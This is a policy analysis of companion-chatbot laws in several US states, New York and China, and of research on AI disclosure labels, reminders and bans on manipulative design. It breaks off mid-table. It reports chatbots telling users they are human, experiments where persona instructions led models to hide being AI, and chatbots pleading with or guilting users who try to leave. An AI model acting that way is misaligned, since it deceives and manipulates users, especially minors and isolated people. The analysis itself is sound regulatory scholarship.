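Of the remaining states' laws, Hawaii's is already in force and the others take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues find that most of these laws require reasonable measures, generally including parental controls, to protect minors from sexual content, manipulation and emotional dependence. Rhode Island's law imposes no special duties towards minors.

Connecticut instead bars operators from offering a companion to minors at all if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Its list of these interactions is longer than in the other states and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. This may be a much harder standard to meet than a duty to take reasonable measures. An operator whose filters stop 999 of every 1,000 harmful replies has probably taken reasonable measures, but it also knows that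 the chatbot is still capable of harmful replies.

Colorado and Georgia require operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages, rather than act only once they learn that a user is a minor. Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that a user will reach sexually explicit features. Several of the twelve laws forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends the ban to other licensed occupations, including dietitians and lawyers. At least eight states have separate laws on mental health chatbots. These rules let state officials act against a chatbot that says "I am a licensed therapist" without having to prove that it deceived anyone.

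### California's Adam's Law

California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in 2025 after conversations with a chatbot. The state Senate approved the final version 39–0.

The law requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that another California law requires phones and computers to collect the user's age at setup and pass an age bracket to apps. Where that information isn't available, as on many websites, the operator must meet the standard of the state's 2024 social media law. Draft regulations under that law would accept facial age estimation or government identification, but not a user's own statement. The date-of-birth screen that Replika introduced after the Italian order would therefore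 not be enough.

An operator that identifies minors and keeps them out has to do little more than publish a description of its age checks. One that lets them in must, from July 1, 2027, apply these default settings, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a copy of the enacted text:

- no persistent memory of earlier conversations;
- no push notifications;
- no more than one hour in a single session;
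- no more than two hours a day with the operator's companion chatbots.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the app may still keep old conversations for the user to reopen if it doesn't build a lasting profile from them. The daily limit equals the average time that Character.AI reported for its users, so it could make a large difference to a typical enthusiast. But the limit applies to each operator separately, so a child who reaches it on one app can open another operator's app.

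These settings target the methods that companies use to bring users back. The law also requires reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children. Some are obvious dangers, such as encouraging self-harm or producing sexual material. Others simulate attachment, such as claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human", expressing romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship. The list also includes excessive flattery, discouraging breaks, and presenting purchases as necessary to continue the relationship.

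Read strictly, the rule on emotion would stop a persona from telling a child "I'll be sad if you go" or "I missed you". The FTC would find it difficult to prove that such a line deceives anyone, but under Adam's Law a prosecutor need only prove that the operator failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the claim.

Adam's Law also bars operators from selling children's personal information or using what a child says in a chat to target advertising, although they may show advertisements related to goods or services the child mentions in the current session. Operators may use information from the chatbot only as far as necessary to provide or maintain the service, protect safety or security, or meet legal needs. This could limit training on children's conversations, including training reward models like Chai's. An operator might argue that training is part of maintaining the service, and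 the text doesn't settle whether it is. But it would be harder to argue that the operator needs a child's personal information to predict who will keep chatting.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator that allows children to use it must assess the chatbot's risks to them and document what it has done to reduce those risks. Independent audits begin in 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Chai and Character.AI both earn far less than that, so the audits will at first cover makers of general assistants rather than companies that specialise in companionship.

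The new law may leave California's minors with less protection for six months. On January 1, 2027, it takes effect and deletes SB 243's three duties to known minors, but the detailed duties that replace them don't start until July 1. Between those dates, the text requires no break reminders and no special measures against sexual content for minors, though the suicide protocol and the conditional notice remain. Operators may well keep the old protections anyway, since removing them for half a year would be hard to defend. The replacement is also looser in one respect, because it requires reminders "periodically" without setting an interval.

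### New York's twelve barred features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's second law, S9051B, on October 28, 2026. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes her as saying that minors will no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". The law makes it illegal to provide "unsafe AI companion features" to a user unless that user is an adult and the operator has established this by an approved method. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve such features, which cover a chatbot that does any of the following:

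1. suggests that it is a person or character who is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions";
2. implies that it has "a personal relationship, professional relationship, or an authority figure role" with the user;
3. presents its output as "personal opinions or emotional appeals";
4. engages in "flattery or sycophancy";
5. raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond answering what the user wrote;
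6. uses health or personal information from an earlier session or "more than twelve hours previously";
7. deceives minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature";
8. has any other feature that the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors;
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug and alcohol abuse;
10. encourages secrecy, self-isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults;
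11. produces output to "optimize user engagement" that overrides its safety guardrails;
12. produces or facilitates sexually explicit material.

Together, the first six items rule out most of what makes a chatbot a companion, such as having opinions, remembering past conversations and asking how the user is. Item 1 also covers fictional characters, so a minor in New York could apparently no longer talk to a model playing a human character from a novel, even in an obvious game. California lets a parent turn the chatbot's memory back on, but New York does not.

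Item 11 applies only where engagement overrides the chatbot's own safety guardrails, so it does not forbid an operator from training a chatbot to keep minors talking. Because the operator writes those guardrails, weak ones would leave little to override. The stricter limits on engagement come indirectly, through the bans on flattery, emotional appeals and memory.

New York also sets a lower threshold for deception than the FTC, which asks how an ordinary member of the targeted group would respond. The state's test for minors includes the "credulous and unthinking" among them, and an output counts as deceptive if it has the capacity or tendency to deceive. New York's main prohibition lacks the "reasonable measures" wording that protects careful operators in California, Oregon and Washington.

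Critics have focused on this breadth. In May 2026, the Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* argued that an earlier version would cover educational and general-purpose tools and effectively ban minors from using them. Gluck told LaCasse that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness" ends and forbidden behaviour begins. Anyone who tests or enforces the list will have to draw that line.

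The law could also change companions abruptly. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, nine weeks after Hochul signed it, and does not require operators to warn users or phase in the changes. When Replika removed erotic roleplay overnight, many of its users grieved. A teenager in New York who has talked to the same persona every night for a year could find on New Year's Day that it no longer claims to know them or remembers anything personal about them. Operators could reduce the shock by explaining the change in advance.

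### Which laws cover a general assistant?

A 16-year-old might use a general-purpose assistant that remembers past conversations mostly for homework, and occasionally to talk about feeling lonely. Whether a companion-chatbot law applies to that assistant depends on how the law defines a companion chatbot.

| Law | Key words of the definition | Is the assistant covered? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" | Probably not |
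| Oregon SB 1546 | "designed to simulate a sustained, human-like platonic, intimate or romantic relationship" | Probably not |
| California SB 243 and Adam's Law | "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship | Probably |
| Washington HB 2225 | "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" | Probably |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | "simulates human conversation and interaction" | Very likely |
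| New York, second law | "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" | Yes |

New York's first law and Oregon's cover only systems designed to do all three of the following: remember the user from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant with memory does the first and often the third, but it usually doesn't ask about emotions unless the user mentions them. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so a company's advertising can help keep a product outside the law. An operator could also argue that a romantic companion is not legally a companion if it never asks unprompted questions about emotions.

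California and Washington define companion chatbots by what a system can do. Eichen and Leong expect California's definition to capture some general-purpose chatbots, because a system can qualify even if nobody built it for companionship. California's exception for productivity tools covers a chatbot used "only" for such purposes, so the student's late-night conversations would take the assistant outside it. Washington's statute exempts stand-alone devices such as smart speakers, but only if they do not sustain a relationship or produce output likely to stir emotions. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* describes the exemption more broadly, as covering general virtual assistants.

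New York's second law is the broadest. It covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, even if nobody would call it a companion. Tools for research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot respond on other subjects. ChatGPT can discuss almost anything, so OpenAI would have to remove the twelve features for minors in New York, including the use of personal details from earlier sessions. A legislature needs a definition this broad to cover the general assistants that some people become attached to, but the same definition applies rules designed for simulated romantic partners to assistants used for homework.

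### Notices for adults, design rules for minors

The next table lists what the six main laws require of an operator, apart from suicide protocols. "Minors" means users under 18 whom the law's age or knowledge test identifies.

| Law | In effect from | Notice that the chatbot is AI | Claiming to be human | Emotional manipulation and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | Nov 5, 2025 | All users, at the start (once a day is enough) and every 3 hours | No rule | No rule |
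| California SB 243 | Jan 1, 2026 | Adults only if they would otherwise be misled; until 2027, minors always, with a break reminder every 3 hours | No rule | No rule |
| Washington HB 2225 | Jan 1, 2027 | All users at the start and every 3 hours; minors every hour | Barred for all users | Eight techniques barred for minors |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Jan 1, 2027 | Adults only if they would think it human; minors always, with a break reminder every 3 hours | Barred for minors | Engagement rewards and guilt at leaving barred for minors |
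| California's Adam's Law | Jan 1, 2027; most duties July 1, 2027 | Minors, "periodically" | Barred for minors | Romance, flattery, claimed emotion and pressure to spend barred for minors; rewards not named |
| New York, second law | Jan 1, 2027 | No new notice | Barred for minors | Flattery, emotional appeals and claimed relationships barred for minors; rewards not named |

These laws do very little for a 40-year-old man whose companion pleads with him when he tries to cancel. In Washington and New York he will be reminded regularly that it is software, which he already knows, and in California and Oregon he may not be told even that. If he were 17, the plea would fall under the rules of Washington, Oregon, Adam's Law or New York's second law. Legislators have a reason to draw the line at 18, since adults have a stronger claim to choose a fiction they enjoy, but most adults have not chosen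 to be pressured when they cancel.

The design rules for children will also affect some adults. Under Adam's Law, an operator that does not determine users' ages must treat them all as children. In New York, operators must also give adults who have not been through an age check the version without the twelve features. People who refuse to show identification or have their face scanned may therefore get a blander companion, and adults who want a romantic one will have to prove their age.

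### Who can sue, and for how much

News reports and legal summaries disagree about damages under these laws. The Decoder's *California set to pass first US law on AI companion chatbots* says users could seek up to $1,000 per incident under SB 243. The statute gives an injured person the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, so $1,000 is the minimum. Gluck's overview says Washington's law provides fixed damages, but her detailed table correctly says it doesn't. BillTrack50 describes a version of New York's second law that let individuals sue, whereas the final text leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

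| Law | Adults covered? | Age assurance | Who can sue | For how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | Yes | None | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | Yes | None | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Washington HB 2225 | Yes, for notices and claims to be human | None | Injured people and the attorney general, under the state's Consumer Protection Act | No fixed sum in the chatbot law |
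| Oregon SB 1546 | Yes, for the conditional notice | None | Injured people only | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California's Adam's Law | Only where the operator does not determine age | Required, unless everyone gets the child protections | Public prosecutors; harmed children or their parents | Prosecutors: up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional. Children: actual damages |
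| New York, second law | Only without an age check | Required | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus restitution and profits |

A fixed minimum of $1,000 per violation matters because the harm from a single message is hard to value in dollars. Suppose an Oregon teenager can show that she was injured by ten chatbot replies that tried to make her feel guilty for saying goodbye, but cannot put a figure on the injury. If a court counts each reply as a violation, she can claim $10,000. Without the minimum, few lawyers would take her case. She also could not rely on the state's attorney general, who has no power to enforce this law, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*.

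California has moved in the opposite direction with Adam's Law, which gives minors many more protections than SB 243 but a weaker right to enforce them. A child can recover only for actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Successive summaries collected by CalMatters (2026) show that earlier versions offered punitive damages and placed a general duty on operators not to expose minors to unreasonable risk. Legislators removed both before passage. A boy who spent $200 on gifts because his companion chatbot said the relationship depended on them could not recover that money under Adam's Law, even though the law requires operators to prevent such appeals.

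He might do better in Washington. The state's Consumer Protection Act covers injury to "business or property", which includes lost money, and a judge may triple the damages, though the increase is capped at $25,000. But that wording makes the Act a poor remedy for distress, the more likely injury in a case about attachment.

Public prosecutors can seek a combined penalty for small harms that no family would sue over. If an operator in California negligently let its companions express romantic interest in 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million, nearly ten times Character.AI's revenue for August 2026. New York's attorney general can also ask a court to order an operator to destroy data it obtained unlawfully, along with any algorithm it trained on that data. If a company trained its reward model on minors' conversations, losing that model could cost it more than the fine.

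## Does telling users they are talking to software work?

The most common requirement in the new state laws, which the EU's AI Act shares, is to tell users that a chatbot is not human. Such a notice could correct a false belief, weaken an attachment or reduce the time people spend in the app. Achieving one of these doesn't mean it will achieve the others, since a user can read the notice, believe it and stay just as attached. Researchers have run many experiments on labels, mostly with people who had never used the chatbot before, but have hardly studied the repeated reminders that the laws require.

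### Do users mistake chatbots for people?

Few adults seem to need to be told that they are talking to software. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked briefly to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it, and a third saw the same label along with the instructions the chatbot was following. Afterwards, 98–99% of each group said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

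People who download an app sold as an AI companion are unlikely to be confused more often than the 1–2% in the experiment. Even that share could matter, because 1% of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users would be 120,000 people. Some of the 1–2% may have just ticked the wrong box, however, and the experiment included no children. A clear notice at the start is easy to add and probably useful for anyone who is mistaken, provided the persona doesn't later contradict it.

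### When the persona says it is human

Many personas contradict the disclosure. In November 2026 Andelka Phillips, a law lecturer at the University of Leicester, asked chatbots on four companion apps and the assistant Pi whether they were human. The Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British body that studies technology and society, published the answers in Phillips's *The Ticker Tape*.

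| Chatbot | Part of its answer | Claims to be human? |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, a time traveller | "Yes, I am. Why do you ask?" | Yes |
| Character.AI, Oscar Wilde | "I am quite human, I assure you" | Yes |
| Nastia, first chatbot | "I'm not quite human, but I feel very much alive in here" | No |
| Nastia, second chatbot | "yes, I'm human" | Yes |
| Nomi | "I definitely think I'm human" | Yes |
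| Kindroid, a time traveller | "I am, mostly" | Yes |
| Pi | "I'm not a human" | No |

The second Nastia chatbot added that it was "fully flesh and blood" and asked what had made her wonder. When Phillips then asked the Nomi chatbot whether anyone on the platform was AI, it answered that it was a Nomi but could not say whether it was "truly an AI".

These few exchanges do not show how often such answers occur. A claim to be human is less troubling when it comes from a chatbot playing Oscar Wilde, because users know that Wilde is dead and the claim is part of the performance. That reasoning does not apply to the second Nastia chatbot, which answered a direct question plainly in the first moments of a conversation.

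Phillips does not describe what else was on the screen, but in January 2026 Character.AI displayed the words "This is A.I." in its chats. The type was so small that *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) suggests the company may have wanted to satisfy transparency rules without spoiling the fiction. A user who is unsure then gets one answer from the company's small label and another from the character. Nobody appears to have tested which one people believe.

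Gausen's team, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how easily a persona produces this contradiction. They asked six models 20 versions of the question, ten times each, under 35 sets of instructions. Under instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models admitted to being AI almost every time. Telling a model it was a 20-year-old woman called Jane cut that rate to below 50% in most cases, although the instructions did not mention hiding anything. An order never to break character reduced it further. When the instructions forbade the model to say it was AI, every model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time in text.

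The team added a line requiring honesty about being AI to the instructions that told models to conceal it, but the models still admitted it less than 25% of the time. The tests used single questions in English and models that are no longer the newest, but Phillips's exchanges show that newer models have the same problem.

Gausen and colleagues propose that a chatbot should always say it is AI when someone asks directly, and otherwise stay in character. They separate what the system is from the role it plays, so a chatbot would have to answer "Are you human?" truthfully but could still say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" For some players, a chatbot playing Wilde would spoil the scene by admitting it is software, but they can avoid this by not asking. Unlike timed reminders, the rule would not interrupt the rest of the fiction.

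An operator could use a filter to detect when users ask whether they are talking to software and replace evasive answers. The team worries that a company building on someone else's model could remove the filter. That is less of a problem where the law places the duty to disclose on the operator, as Washington's will from January 2027. The larger weakness is that the filter works only when users ask, so people who never suspect they are talking to software still depend on the on-screen notice.

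### Do labels weaken attachment?

Empathy seems to lose some of its value when people think it comes from a machine. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations and received replies. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to humans. People found the replies attributed to humans more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, the main things a companion persona offers.

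Telling users they are talking to software usually has a small effect. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labeled as human 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than advice labeled as AI. The quality of the reply can outweigh the label. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* found that people rated a chatbot's answers to medical questions as more empathic than physicians' answers, whichever label the answers carried.

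Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found no reliable effect of labels. They asked people to rate advice for a friend facing a break-up, with a human label, an AI label or none. The analysis covered 641 people and excluded 288 others who could not recall what they had been told about the author. Ratings were slightly lower under the AI label throughout. For AI-written advice, the apparent wish to help scored 4.13 out of 5 with an AI label, 4.27 with no label and 4.32 with a human label. None of the differences between labels passed the study's strict test for statistical significance.

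*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how a label affects bonding, rather than how people rate a paragraph. In the experiment, 334 German students answered eight increasingly personal questions and read a partner's answers to them. Those answers came from either a human or a language model playing a fictional student, and the label did not always match the true source. Students rated closeness by choosing among nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. Those who thought their partner was human ended at 4.17 on average, and those who thought it was AI at 3.72. The AI label slowed the growth of closeness but did not prevent it. Closeness rose by 1.03 points during the exchange among students who thought their partner was AI, compared with 1.21 among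 the others.

Even this probably overstates what a legal notice can do. Kleinert and colleagues compared people who believed their partner was AI with people who believed it was human. Replika subscribers already believe their partner is AI, so a notice wouldn't change what they believe. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made the fair comparison, between a chatbot with a label and the same chatbot without one. The label had no detectable effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot, and the results rule out a change of more than about 5 points on a 100-point scale. People had not overlooked the label, since 98% of those who saw only the label remembered it.

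Established users describe feeling attached to a chatbot while knowing it is software. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* calls this "dual consciousness", and quotes a Replika user who knows "in the back of my head that she's an AI" and is happy with her anyway. The review also describes a three-week study in which a chatbot that disclosed more about itself drew more disclosure from users and seemed more intimate to them. What a chatbot writes can therefore strengthen a bond even when users know what it is. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* found emotional attachment in about a fifth of the Character.AI users' posts it analysed, although the service tells users in every chat that the character is not real. People who post about an app are keener on it than most users, but they are also the users that lawmakers worried about attachment have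 in mind.

### Could a reminder make things worse?

Two public health and media researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that mandatory reminders may fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasoning:

1. People in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to, and this does not stop them becoming attached.
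2. Many confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or tell others. Confiding deepens closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment.
3. People who get support from a chatbot are often sad that it isn't human. Someone who feels that nothing else supports them may feel lonelier when an app brings this up.
4. In the worst case, a reminder that the companion does not exist in this world could encourage a suicidal person to try to join it. The last message of one young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish.

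The first point is well supported, but the evidence for the second is mixed. Kirk and colleagues found that people assigned to discuss personal matters with a chatbot grew more comfortable revealing things to it than people assigned to discuss politics. The gap rose from 4 points on a 100-point scale in the first week to 9 in the fourth. This fits the idea that confiding in a chatbot makes people more willing to confide in it again. But the students in Kleinert's study wrote shorter answers when they thought their partner was AI, which suggests that the label can also make people hold back, at least with a stranger. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo may be right only about people who sought out a chatbot for its discretion, and not about those who happened to encounter one.

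Users' accounts support the third point. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant told a companion, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as if there was no one else. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* also reports that a character's artificial nature can cause users pain. These accounts show that the thought of talking to an AI can hurt, but not that a banner makes users think it more often or that the pain lasts. The participant in the first study had the thought without being prompted by a notice. The fourth point rests on a single message, so it is a reason for care but can't be used to estimate risk.

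The label experiments cannot settle this because they did not test the relevant people. Kleinert and colleagues excluded anyone with mental health problems or in treatment, and nobody in their study had an existing relationship with a companion chatbot. On balance, the argument counts against sending everyone the same reminder on a fixed schedule, but it does not justify dropping notices altogether. The two researchers call for studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them and, according to Michigan State University (2026), of which wording works best.

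Current laws leave some room for this. Requiring reminders at least every three hours sets only a maximum gap, so an operator could send the notice early, at a calmer moment, if its software detects a conversation about grief or self-harm as the deadline approaches. It could also reword the notice. "I'm an AI, and your sister might like to hear this too" gives the same fact as "You are not talking to a human" and also suggests someone else to talk to.

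### Do reminders shorten use?

There appear to be no published trials of repeated "not human" reminders on companion apps, or of the break reminders that California and Oregon require for minors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that lists periodic reminders among possible remedies, says such measures still need testing where people use them. *CompanionSim* (2026) cites studies in which standard disclaimers often had little effect in real use.

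*Safety Nudges* (2026) comes closest to testing whether such reminders work. It describes a browser extension that showed risk warnings to American users of ChatGPT and Claude during their conversations. Behaviour differed between the weeks of the study, but the researchers do not attribute this to the warnings, because people may have had different tasks or become more careful once they knew what the research was about. They also could not tell whether users would keep noticing the warnings after the novelty wore off. This problem is much worse for a reminder that appears every day for a year.

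Research on social media suggests how a break prompt might work, but the evidence is indirect, because leaving a video feed does not mean leaving someone who seems to care. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists earlier designs that interrupt people, including a screen that gradually fades and a dialog that asks after 20 minutes in an app whether to leave or continue. Over three hours, that dialog would interrupt nine times, while the state laws require one reminder. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of short-video scrolling, uses the ordinary screen-time reminder as the baseline for judging newer designs. The study also kept cases in which people went back to scrolling soon after an interruption, since a quick return may mean that the interruption had failed. A trial on a companion app would need to keep such cases too, and to measure the whole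 day's use rather than the minutes until someone first closes the app.

The three-hour interval is a problem even if the reminders work, because most sessions probably end before one is due. Chai reports an average session of 90 minutes, and Character.AI reported two hours per user per day. De Freitas and his co-authors write that companion apps boast of sessions as long as those on gaming platforms. But averages do not show how many sessions last three hours. For a rough estimate, suppose a user who is still in a session is equally likely to stop at any minute. The share of sessions that last at least *t* minutes is then e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average length in minutes.

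| Average session | Sessions that reach 1 hour | Sessions that reach 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 14% | 0.2% |
| 90 minutes | 51% | 14% |

Real sessions will not follow this curve exactly, but the difference between hourly and three-hour reminders is large enough that some error would not erase it. An hourly reminder, which Washington will require for minors, reaches a large part of the audience, while a three-hour reminder reaches only the longest sessions, where a prompt to stop could do the most good. Those sessions may also include many of the isolated people who Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear would be hurt by a "not human" message.

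Heavy use can also consist of many short visits. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, found that a more relational persona increased the number of sessions by 7.3% and total time by 11.4%, with a session defined as ending after an hour of inactivity. If an operator restarts the clock after each break, a user who chats for two hours before school, an hour at lunch and two and a half hours at night never sees a three-hour reminder, but would see it if the operator counted total time per day.

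### Telling users what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave their third group new information, on a card quoting the chatbot's instructions: the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any notice, by 13.1 with the AI label alone and by 6.3 with the instructions on display. People who saw the instructions also rated the chatbot about 5 points colder and found the conversation more manipulative.

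This is the best evidence that a notice can change how a chatbot affects people, but it concerns a disclosure that companion-chatbot laws do not require. An equivalent for a companion might read, "We train this character on what keeps users talking." That would tell most users something new. De Freitas's finding that curiosity is less effective at keeping people engaged once they sense manipulation also suggests that such a notice could have an effect.

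This finding about politics may not carry over to companionship, though. Someone with an opinion on a policy has a reason to resist an argument, whereas a lonely user wants the conversation to go on. The disclosure also did not make people leave. After the two required messages, those who had seen the instructions wrote slightly more and stayed longer than the unlabelled group, perhaps partly because they were arguing back. The effect may weaken with repetition, and it depends on the company describing its purpose honestly. A company could describe the same training as "We personalise replies to improve your experience" without alarming anyone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

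A notice about what happens to conversations would correct another likely mistake. People who confide in a chatbot because it won't gossip may assume that what they type goes no further, but an operator may use it to train models, and Character.AI's bankruptcy showed that it can pass to a buyer along with the business. A short notice when a user first shares something intimate would help more than a clause in a privacy policy, because the user could still decide what to hold back. No experiment appears to have tested this on companion users, but it would probably make them more careful with secrets without reducing their affection for the persona.

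### Matching the notice to the aim

| Notice | Correcting a false belief | Weakening attachment | Shortening use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label at the start | Works for the few who are mistaken | Little or nothing for those who already know | No evidence |
| Honest answer to "are you human?" | Works for those who ask | Untested | Untested |
| Repeated "not human" reminder | Adds little to the first notice | Untested, and may distress isolated users | Untested |
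| Break prompt | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Plausible, but too rare at three hours |
| What the persona is trained to do | Works if specific and true | Plausible, from a political experiment | No sign of it in that experiment |
| How the company uses chats | Should work if timely | Untested | Untested |

California's and Oregon's reminders for minors combine a prompt to take a break with a notice that the chatbot is not human. The two messages have different purposes and risks, and an operator could test them separately at almost no cost. It would randomly assign adult accounts to receive the break prompt, the "not human" notice, both or neither, then compare daily use and reported loneliness over several months. Chai and Meta have run A/B tests of this size to find out what keeps people talking.

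## Can rules on manipulative design be defined, tested and enforced?

A design rule can protect users who never read a notice. To enforce one, officials need to identify which designs break it, prove that a particular app has such a design, and impose a penalty larger than what the company earns from it. Most state rules on emotional manipulation do not take effect until 2027, so the evidence so far comes from the wording of the laws, researchers' tests of chatbots and some calculations.

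### Four targets for a rule

A legislator who wants to stop companion chatbots from pleading with users who say goodnight could ban a purpose, an output, a feature or an effect.

| Target | Example | What an official must prove | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Oregon: rewards meant to maximise a minor's time in the app | What the operator was trying to achieve | Pleading that training produced without anyone intending it |
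| Output | Washington: simulated loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to leave | What the chatbot wrote | New wording, and tactics not on the list |
| Feature | California: memory and notifications on by default for minors | How the operator set up the app | Anything the chatbot writes during a permitted session |
| Effect | China: inducing emotional dependence | What happened to users, and why | Harm that is slow, rare or hard to trace to the app |

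Banning a design purpose would target the business model most directly, but proving that purpose would depend on internal records. Chai published its aim of keeping users talking, but after such a ban, staff at other companies could write "satisfaction" instead of "retention" and train the same model. A regulator could therefore treat results as evidence of intent. If an operator's own A/B test showed that a reward brought teenagers back more often, and the operator then released it to everyone, the wording of its records would matter less.

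Transcripts can prove that a chatbot produced a banned output, and anyone with an account can collect them. But language models can express the same pressure in endless ways. A list that bans appeals to guilt would still allow appeals to curiosity, and a general ban on prolonging the relationship could also prohibit harmless conversation, such as a good joke that keeps the user talking.

Rules about features are the easiest to check. An inspector can open a new account as a 14-year-old and see within minutes whether notifications are on. But these rules can block helpful uses of a feature along with harmful ones. Switching off memory stops a chatbot from using a child's secrets to keep her talking, but it also stops the chatbot from remembering that her grandmother has died.

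Legislators care most about how a design affects users, but this is also the hardest thing to prove. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, most of the people who showed signs of dependence would have done so with any version of the chatbot, and nobody could tell which of them the design had affected. A regulator could prove such an effect across thousands of users, but hardly ever for a particular person.

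### China's rules

China combines all four approaches in its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. They cover services that "simulate the personality traits, thinking patterns, and communication styles of natural persons" to provide emotional care or companionship, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

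Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the measures article by article. These are the provisions that bear most directly on attachment:

- **Dependence.** Providers may not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also may not design a service to replace real social contact.
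- **Manipulation.** Providers may not use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' rights and interests.
- **Reminders.** Providers must tell users that they are interacting with AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, pop-ups must repeat this, and a further reminder must appear after every two hours of continuous use.
- **Exit.** Users must have an easy way to leave, such as a button, a voice command or a typed keyword. Once a user asks to leave, the provider must promptly stop and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.
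- **Closure.** A provider that ends a service must warn users in advance where possible.

Unlike the US lists of banned replies, the exit rule applies to adults as well as children. It also requires the regulator to check only whether the chatbot kept going after the user asked to stop, not whether a sentence expresses guilt, loneliness or affection. The closure rule addresses the distress people feel when a companion vanishes, but it does not seem to cover a sudden change of personality in a service that stays open.

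Minors may not have virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. Older people get extra safety warnings.

The dependence rules are much vaguer. An operator that finds more signs of dependence has to send more reminders, so it has little reason to look. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), an article in a Chinese university journal, criticises the measures for imprecise definitions and for leaving the status of some regulated companies unclear. It also calls for regulators to consider a user's mental state when identifying vulnerable groups, which would cover a severely depressed 40-year-old whom age-based rules leave out.

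In China, providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial authorities before launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers users' ages, how long they use the service, and how the provider handles emergencies. App stores must check that an app has completed the assessment process before listing it. Chinese regulators can therefore see usage data before anyone complains, while most US officials would have to start an investigation to get it. Latham & Watkins think the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

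### Four goodbyes under three laws

Suppose a 15-year-old types "I'm going to bed, goodnight". The operator knows her age, and no role-play is under way. The chatbot might give any of these four replies:

1. "Good night! I enjoyed our chat."
2. "Before you go, want to see how the story ends?"
3. "I'll be so lonely without you."
4. "No. You're not leaving."

No court has interpreted any of the three laws on this point, so the table contains predictions.

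| Reply | Washington HB 2225 | New York's second law | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
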